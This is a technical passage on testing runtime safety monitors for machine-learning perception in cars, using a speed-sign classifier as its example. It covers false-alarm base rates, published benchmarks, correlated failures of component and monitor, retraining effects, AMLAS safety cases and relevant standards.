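Even a monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can give mostly false alarms if unsafe conditions are rare. Suppose conditions are unsafe 0.1% of the time, and the monitor detects 95% of unsafe moments but also raises an alarm in 2% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 moments, 100 are unsafe and produce 95 true alarms. The other 99,900 produce 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 is true.

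In general, if the unsafe state holds for a share $\pi$ of the time, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance that an alarm is true is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the speed-sign test set, 12% of the images belong to the "stop" state. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 87% of the "stop" warnings would be true. The monitor would look far more trustworthy in the laboratory than on the road, but only because the laboratory data contain a larger share of dangerous images.

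The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms on the road to be true. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3,150 independent safe cases without a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are equally likely in all safe conditions, which is probably too pessimistic. A monitor is most likely to raise a false "stop" warning when the haze is almost thick enough to justify one. Suppose 10% of the safe test images are borderline cases with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the rest never cause a false alarm. The false-alarm rate in the test is then 2%. If borderline conditions make up only 1% of safe driving, the rate on the road is 0.2%, and about one alarm in three is true. Engineers therefore need the false-alarm rate for each condition and an estimate of how common that condition is.

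Misses are also hard to measure on the road because unsafe conditions are rare. If unsafe conditions come in ten-minute spells of fog and hold 0.1% of the time, a car meets one spell about every 167 hours. Collecting 3,000 spells would take 500,000 hours of driving, or 500 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day. It therefore makes sense to use artificial degradation for most of the testing on misses. Testers can then check whether the results carry over to a smaller set of real foggy drives. False alarms are much easier to measure in real traffic, because ordinary driving has plenty of safe cases.

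### Published benchmarks

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of monitors across many kinds of degradation in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets, and the monitors performed poorly. They made the datasets from German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10, using weather effects, noise, severe camera faults, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar classes. To imitate real use, they kept the altered images out of the monitors' development and tuned every setting on ordinary images.

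All three monitors are OOD detectors. ALOOC tries to reconstruct each image and flags those it reconstructs badly. Outside-the-Box checks the component's activations, and ODIN uses a rescaled version of its confidence. The table shows how well each distinguished ordinary German signs from other images, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

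A perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores 0 and a monitor that is always wrong scores −1. In this test, $TP$ is the number of unfamiliar or altered images that the monitor flags, and $TN$ is the number of ordinary images that it accepts.

| Images to detect | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
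| German signs in heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs in heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German signs after an adversarial attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

ALOOC was very good at detecting heavy snow but worse than chance at detecting heavy fog. A team that tested it only on snow would have missed the problem with fog. Across all the datasets, the differences between the three monitors were not statistically significant.

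The published error rates are harder to interpret. Each monitor is listed as detecting the same share of altered signs in snow and in fog, while ALOOC's false-alarm rate rises from 0% to 93%. It would make more sense for the false-alarm rate to stay the same and the detection rate to change, because the ordinary signs should be the same in both tests and only the weather differs. The detection and false-alarm figures may have been swapped. A swap would not change the correlation coefficient, so the table would still be correct.

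The benchmark also measured whether the monitors helped the system. On ordinary traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96 on the same coefficient. With a monitor that could cancel its answers, the score fell to between 0.50 and 0.64. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such monitors don't provide enough confidence for safety-critical use. Their conclusion doesn't extend directly to state monitors, since none of the three monitors learned from the component's failures. But the results suggest measuring both whether a state monitor identifies the right state and whether the car does better when it acts on the monitor's answer.

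*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a later survey, found no agreed way to make such comparisons. Researchers choose their own datasets and measures, and they usually create test data by adding artificial corruption to standard image collections or by changing the weather in a simulator. One common measure is the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of good ones, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, if unsafe conditions hold 0.1% of the time, even a monitor that caught all of them would raise about 50 false alarms for every true one.

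The survey also cites evidence that tests on stored images are too optimistic, because simulated drives exposed safety violations that the stored images did not. In a simulator, engineers can replay the same drive with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. Simulated scenes still differ from real ones, and real recordings never include every hazard, so neither kind of test can replace the other. Most studies evaluate only the warning, not what the system does next. This is a serious omission for a state monitor, because the purpose of its warning is to make the system slow down, stop or hand over to a driver.

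### What practitioners find difficult

Naveed and colleagues found that research on monitoring often overlooks the problems practitioners face. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about these problems. The interviewees develop safety-critical machine learning, mainly for cars and telecommunications. Ten interviews can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

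Five of the ten had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. They got little help from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars. According to one engineer, the standard gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only prescribes a development process for software. A team that wants to claim a miss rate below 0.1% therefore has to derive and defend that figure itself.

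The interviewees had similar trouble with test conditions. A requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" doesn't specify how much rain, snow or darkness to include. Degraded datasets partly solve this by turning "varying weather" into a checkable list of types and strengths of degradation, but they don't determine how common each condition should be in the test.

Four interviewees could see only the inputs and outputs of the machine-learning model, in one case because the supplier would not reveal more. This access is enough to build and test a state monitor, but the carmaker has to know about every update. If the supplier replaces the component without telling the carmaker, the monitor's labels may become wrong.

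Engineers should measure a monitor's delay on the computer that will be in the car, because computing power there is limited. One engineer wanted monitors that need very little of it. In the 2021 benchmark, the monitors used about 96% of the total processing time. On a laptop-class processor, the ALOOC monitor took 0.22 seconds per image, while the classifier took 0.007 seconds. At that speed, ALOOC could not have kept up with a camera that supplies ten images a second.

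Another interviewee objected to relying on the monitor alone, saying that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead". Heyn and colleagues report the view that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Testing the monitor separately is necessary to achieve this, but it cannot show whether the monitor and the model fail on the same inputs.

### What a credible test report contains

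- The versions of the component and the monitor, the operating conditions, and the accuracy thresholds with the reasons for them.
- Separate results for new signs, new strengths, new types of degradation and real drives.
- The number of independent cases in each operating state, with confidence intervals that allow for related images.
- The component's measured accuracy in each condition, with its margin of error and a note of any condition too close to a threshold to label reliably.
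- The full confusion matrix, with a separate limit on how often the monitor reports "normal" in a "stop" condition.
- False alarms per hour of ordinary driving, and the share of warnings likely to be true given how rare unsafe conditions are.
- The delay between the start of an unsafe condition and the car's response, measured on the car's own computer.
- Accidents and unnecessary interventions in the same simulated drives with and without the monitor.

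## Do the monitor and the component fail together?

Testing the monitor on its own leaves out a figure on which safety depends, the share of the component's errors that the monitor accepts. The chance that the component misreads a sign and the monitor stays silent about it is

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{component wrong}) \times P(\text{monitor silent} \mid \text{component wrong})$$

where the bar means "given that". Suppose the sign reader misreads 2% of signs, and the monitor missed 5% of the unsafe cases in its own test. If it also misses 5% of the component's errors on the road, 0.1% of all readings are undetected errors. If it is silent on 60% of those errors, the figure is 1.2%, twelve times as high.

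The same monitor can have a low miss rate in testing and a high one on the road. Suppose its testers use only images of signs in haze and blur, and it misses 5% of the component's errors on them. On the road, 58% of the component's errors occur on clear images, which the monitor always accepts. If it misses 5% of the remaining errors, it misses 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.05, or about 60%, of all the component's errors.

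Even the perfect state monitor in the earlier example of 10,000 readings accepted 194 of the component's 359 errors, or 54%.

The averages can mislead even if the monitor and the component don't influence each other. Suppose 90% of signs are easy. The component misreads 1% of these, and the monitor would miss 2% of such errors. The other 10% are hard, with 11% misread and 32% of errors missed. Averaged over all signs, the rates are still 2% and 5%, but undetected errors now make up 0.37% of readings. If $e$ is the component's error rate on each kind of sign and $m$ is the monitor's miss rate,

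$$P(\text{undetected error}) = \bar e\,\bar m + \operatorname{Cov}(e,m) = 0.0010 + 0.0027$$

The covariance is positive when the component's error rate and the monitor's miss rate are high on the same signs, and negative when the monitor misses fewer errors on the signs the component finds hardest. If the monitor missed 5.5% of errors on easy signs and 0.5% on hard ones, its average miss rate would still be 5%, but undetected errors would fall to 0.055%. Designers should therefore aim for a monitor that leaves fewer errors undetected than it would if it failed independently of the component.

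Training on degraded datasets is one way to attempt this, because the labels make the monitor strictest in the conditions where the component does worst. In the example of 10,000 readings, random alarms on 3% of them would miss 97% of the errors, while the state monitor would miss 54%. This advantage depends on how well the monitor's training conditions match those in which the component fails on the road.

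### What they have in common

In the speed-sign experiment, the component and the monitor receive the same image. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the last clear frame, the component reads an old sign and the monitor outputs "normal". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warn of such common-cause failures when a component and its monitor rely on similar input data.

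The monitor and the component can also fail together because they share photographs. If none of the photographs used to produce the monitor's labels shows a sign partly hidden by leaves, the component's measured accuracy will be higher than its real accuracy on roads with many trees, and the monitor will have no examples of the problem. The designers' list of hazards can have the same effect. A team that thinks only of haze and blur may train both networks on those, leaving both unprepared for snow stuck to a sign.

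A monitor that reads the component's activations relies on the same internal features as the component. If those features don't distinguish a worn 30 from an 80, the monitor may miss the error too. Bloomfield and colleagues think a confidence score computed as part of the component's prediction is unlikely to be diverse enough to serve as a monitor by itself. A state monitor is a separate network, so it doesn't use the component's features, but two networks trained on similar pictures may still fail on the same images.

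*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists five ways to make machine-learning components dissimilar. The table adapts the list to a component and its monitor.

| What differs | Problem it helps with | Speed-sign experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy data | Different photographs from the same collection |
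| Type of model | Weaknesses of one type of model | Both are neural networks |
| Software framework | Faults in the framework | Depends on the car |
| Inputs | Local weaknesses of a model | Same image |
| Hardware | Hardware failures | Depends on the car |

Delseny and colleagues consider it an open problem to estimate how far such differences prevent common failures. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9. If the sensors' errors are independent, a majority vote raises both figures to 0.991. But if an object is absent from the training data, all the sensors may consistently miss it, in which case the vote doesn't help.

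For a sign reader, the most useful way to make the monitor differ from the component is probably to give it different inputs. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) suggests two checks that don't depend on the camera. A moisture sensor can measure fog and update the classifier's expected accuracy. A GPS unit can confirm that the car is on a British motorway, where a reading of 30 mph is probably wrong. However, the moisture sensor can't detect grease on the lens, and GPS can't expose a wrong reading that is plausible for the road.

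### When a better component makes the car less safe

Even a monitor with its own sensor can become less effective when the component changes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. The component was a single neural network that did all the driving and learned by trial and error. The monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked obstacles with a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), estimated their relative speed, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close.

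The researchers saved five versions of the component as training progressed, and kept the monitor unchanged. They built 2,400 test scenarios from 150 routes and four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. Every version drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each drive exactly, with the monitor running, to find out whether it would have prevented any crash.

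The researchers let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. They counted all earlier alarms as false. They defined coverage as the share of the component's crashes that the monitor prevented.

The table compares the second and fifth versions of the component, the two safest when driving without the monitor.

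| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, version 5 was safer than version 2 without the monitor but more dangerous with it. In normal traffic, version 2 would have crashed 50 times in 100 km, and the monitor would have prevented 38 of those crashes. Version 5 would have crashed 29 times, with 16 or 17 prevented. The extra training removed about 21 crashes per 100 km, but the monitor would have prevented those anyway, and about 12 that it could not prevent remained.

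The reason is that coverage is an average over different kinds of error:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_k q_k\,c_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of the component's errors that are of kind $k$, and $c_k$ is the share of those errors that the monitor catches. Training the component changes $q_k$, so coverage can fall even if the monitor still catches the same share of each kind of error.

An engineer who measured coverage with version 2 and reused it for version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the component and the monitor together whenever the component changes.

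The fall in coverage is too large to be chance, since each version drove 600 scenarios at each traffic level. The increase in crashes with the monitor is less certain, especially in normal traffic, where it was only 4%. All five versions also came from one training run, so the experiment can't show how often further training has this effect. The monitored car still became safer from version 1 to version 5, with crashes in normal traffic falling from 0.228 to 0.125 per km.

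Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of its size in real cars. Their simulated car was far too dangerous for any road. The experiment's design also let the monitor prevent crashes but never cause one. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that is between two and six a minute, and on a real road some of them could lead to rear-end collisions.

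This experiment used a different kind of monitor, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a state monitor. The same effect is still plausible for a sign reader, because developers often respond to failures in haze by training it on hazy images. The errors that remain are then more likely to be on clear images, which a state monitor accepts.

### How retraining makes labels out of date

Retraining the component can also make some of the monitor's labels wrong. This is dangerous when the new version has higher average accuracy but does worse in strong blur, because the old monitor will keep reporting "normal" there.

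Updating the labels doesn't necessarily make the car safer. Suppose developers retrain the sign reader in the 10,000-reading example. Its accuracy rises from 55% to 90% in the "restricted" conditions and from 25% to 80% in the "stop" conditions, and stays the same elsewhere. Accuracy is now above the 70% threshold in every condition, so the new label is always "normal". The table shows the results for a perfect state monitor, with slowdowns counted as rejections.

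| | Component's errors | Errors accepted | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 359 | 194 | 135 |
| After retraining, old labels | 234 | 194 | 260 |
| After retraining, new labels | 234 | 234 | 0 |

With new labels, the component makes 125 fewer errors, but the car acts on 40 more errors. That increase may be acceptable because the monitor no longer rejects any correct readings, but engineers should make the choice deliberately. They could review the accuracy thresholds whenever the component changes. With a threshold of 95%, for example, the monitor would still flag the old "restricted" and "stop" conditions.

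Measuring the component again takes fairly little work, because engineers can reuse the degraded images. For the speed signs, they would run the new component on 102,750 small images, recalculate the 25 accuracies, retrain the monitor if any label has changed, and test the two together. They should not let the component's developers train on the same images, or the new accuracies will be too high and the new labels too lenient.

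Monitors that depend on the component's internals are more sensitive to changes in the component. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to output a confidence value with each prediction. They warn that any change to the model requires a new threshold for that value, which may be impractical in some applications. They also describe attribution-based confidence, which adapts automatically because it always tests the current version of the component. It repeatedly alters the most influential parts of an input and counts how often the component's answer stays the same. However, the component must process many altered copies of each input, and it can give the same wrong answer to all of them.

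Bloomfield and colleagues recommend releasing changes in phases, because the full effect of changing a machine-learning component is hard to predict. During such a release, some cars in a fleet run the old component and others run the new one. Each car should therefore receive the component and its matching monitor as a pair, and block any mismatched combination from running.

### Updating the safety case

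Researchers at the University of York, including some who worked on the speed-sign monitor, developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process for assuring machine-learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Engineers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, and then gather evidence about the data, training, verification and deployment. A safety case links this evidence to the hazards of the whole system.

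Engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update after the first release. They list their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, check the vehicle's computer against them, and test the component on that computer. Paterson and colleagues describe a sign detector whose numerical weights have to be stored less precisely in the car than in the laboratory. This can reduce its accuracy, so engineers must repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

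The same precaution applies to a state monitor's labels. If engineers measure the component's accuracy before compressing it for the car, some labels may already be wrong at release.

AMLAS distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements during operation and can trigger a recovery, such as switching to another component. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. AMLAS was applied to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, and clinical use revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then had to revise its hazard analysis, and relabelling the monitor's data could not have substituted for that revision.

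Repeating the whole process after each update would be expensive, so Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance", which would reuse the parts of the safety case that a change doesn't affect. It has three stages:

1. *Initial development.* Engineers use AMLAS to build the component and its safety case. They then create monitors for the assumptions that would invalidate the case if they changed.
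2. *Change analysis.* A monitor's warning or a developer's wish to improve the component triggers a review. People, not software, judge how the change affects the safety case. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining the component.
3. *Redevelopment.* Engineers retrain the component, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS, recreate the monitors where necessary, and release everything together.

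Developers can save work in the second stage by limiting what they change. For instance, they might retrain only the last few layers of a network. Evidence about the old training data could then remain valid, and engineers would have to justify only the new data.

Even with the other layers frozen, changing the last layer can alter the component's answer to any image, so engineers still have to measure its accuracy again in every condition. Terrosi and colleagues' result is a stronger objection, because it means that even an unchanged monitor needs testing again with the new component. Transfer assurance can save effort on documents and data, but it shouldn't be a reason to skip the joint test.

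Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model. They also lack guidance on when to collect new data, divide a class into subclasses, or narrow the conditions of use. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

### Does a learned monitor need its own monitor?

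A sceptic can object that if a neural network needs a monitor because nobody can verify it, so does a monitor that is a neural network. A second monitor would only move the problem again. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this by keeping machine learning out of the monitor in their templates, because they want more confidence in the monitor than in the component and fear that machine learning could make the monitor's behaviour impossible to verify.

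Defenders reply that the monitor has a narrower task, which engineers can test directly. A state monitor only has to assign each image to one of three operating states, without reading the sign, and engineers know the correct state for every degraded test image.

Engineers can test the monitor directly, but only in conditions they can reproduce. On the road, they don't know the true operating state, just as they don't know the true speed limit. It is also doubtful that the monitor's task is easier because it is narrower. The speed-sign monitor got 8% of its test images wrong, while the component got 2% of the clean images wrong. These figures measure different tasks, but they give no reason to assume that the monitor is more reliable than the component.

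The objection is strongest when a safety case relies on the learned monitor for its final guarantee, and weaker when the monitor is used only to reduce risk. A monitor that catches half of the component's errors still halves the number that go undetected, which reduces risk as long as its false alarms don't create new dangers. The chain of monitors can then end with something engineers can assure by conventional means, such as a fixed speed cap, which would fit Bloomfield and Rushby's layers of protection.

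### What standards and regulators ask

A car can misread a sign in haze without any part being broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards of this kind, which arise from a system's performance limits or an incomplete specification rather than from a malfunction (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*). Joint failure of the component and the monitor belongs in the same category, since both can work as designed and still be wrong.

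Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS contributed to the development of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. They recommend combining AMLAS with standards such as ISO 21448 that cover the safety of the wider system. In aviation, engineers could use a separate monitor for each of the three targets in EASA's guidance (the input, the output and the situation representation). This would give them several views of a failure, but if all three monitors depend on one camera, a fault in that camera could affect them all.

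Delseny and colleagues argue that the older standards, ISO 26262 and the main aviation standards for systems and software, don't properly address the new kinds of error that machine learning introduces. Bensalem and colleagues complain that standards and guidelines give only high-level principles and leave the choice of methods to interpretation. They wrote before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, so their complaint may now be less true of cars. They recommend analysing the machine-learning component in detail and also testing the whole system.

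IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, uses the probability that a system fails when it is needed, and this measure also applies to monitors. A monitor is needed when the component is wrong, so its probability of failure is $P(\text{monitor silent} \mid \text{component wrong})$. This probability depends on how often the component makes each kind of error in use, so a value measured with one version of the component may not apply to the next.

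NHTSA asked Tesla to list the conditions its degradation detector cannot recognise, which is close to asking when the detector and the driving system fail together. Investigators could compare that list with the conditions in which the driving system performs poorly, to find those in which neither the system nor the detector protects the driver.

### A joint test

Without collecting new data, the speed-sign researchers could make a first estimate of how often the monitor and the component fail together. They would run both networks on the monitor's 20,550 test images and sort the results into four groups, according to whether the component was right and whether the monitor warned. In their published results, they compare the monitor's outputs only with the operating states.

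The monitor and the component together could perform better than the monitor's accuracy suggests. In a "stop" condition, the images that the monitor mistakes for "normal" are probably the sharpest ones, which the component is more likely to read correctly, so some of these mistakes would be harmless. In a "normal" condition, the monitor may report "restricted" for a dull photograph that the component also misreads. A test that compares the monitor's output with the operating state counts this useful warning as a false alarm.

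Testers should therefore compare the two networks' mistakes within each condition as well as overall. Suppose the monitor raises no alarm on 5% of all images in a "stop" condition. If it raises no alarm on only 2% of the images that the component misreads, it performs better than its average on the images that most need an alarm. If that figure is 15%, the two networks tend to fail on the same images.

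A convincing test would also need labelled recordings of real drives in which clear weather and rare faults occur as often as they do on the road. The number of independent component errors in the recordings limits what the test can show. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of errors, engineers need 59 independent errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the component errs on 2% of readings, collecting that many errors takes about 3,000 independent readings.

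Researchers could find out which common causes matter most by training three monitors for the same component. The first would use the same photographs and camera as the component, the second would use new photographs from the same camera, and the third would use a different sensor. If the second monitor accepts a smaller share of the component's errors than the first, the shared photographs were part of the problem. If only the third does, the shared camera is the more likely cause.

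The researchers should then retrain the component several times, from different starting points and with different training data, and repeat the test on each version, once with the old monitor and once with an updated one. They could replay the same simulated drives for every pair of component and monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did, but they should let false alarms affect the driving so that the test also counts any crashes the monitor causes.
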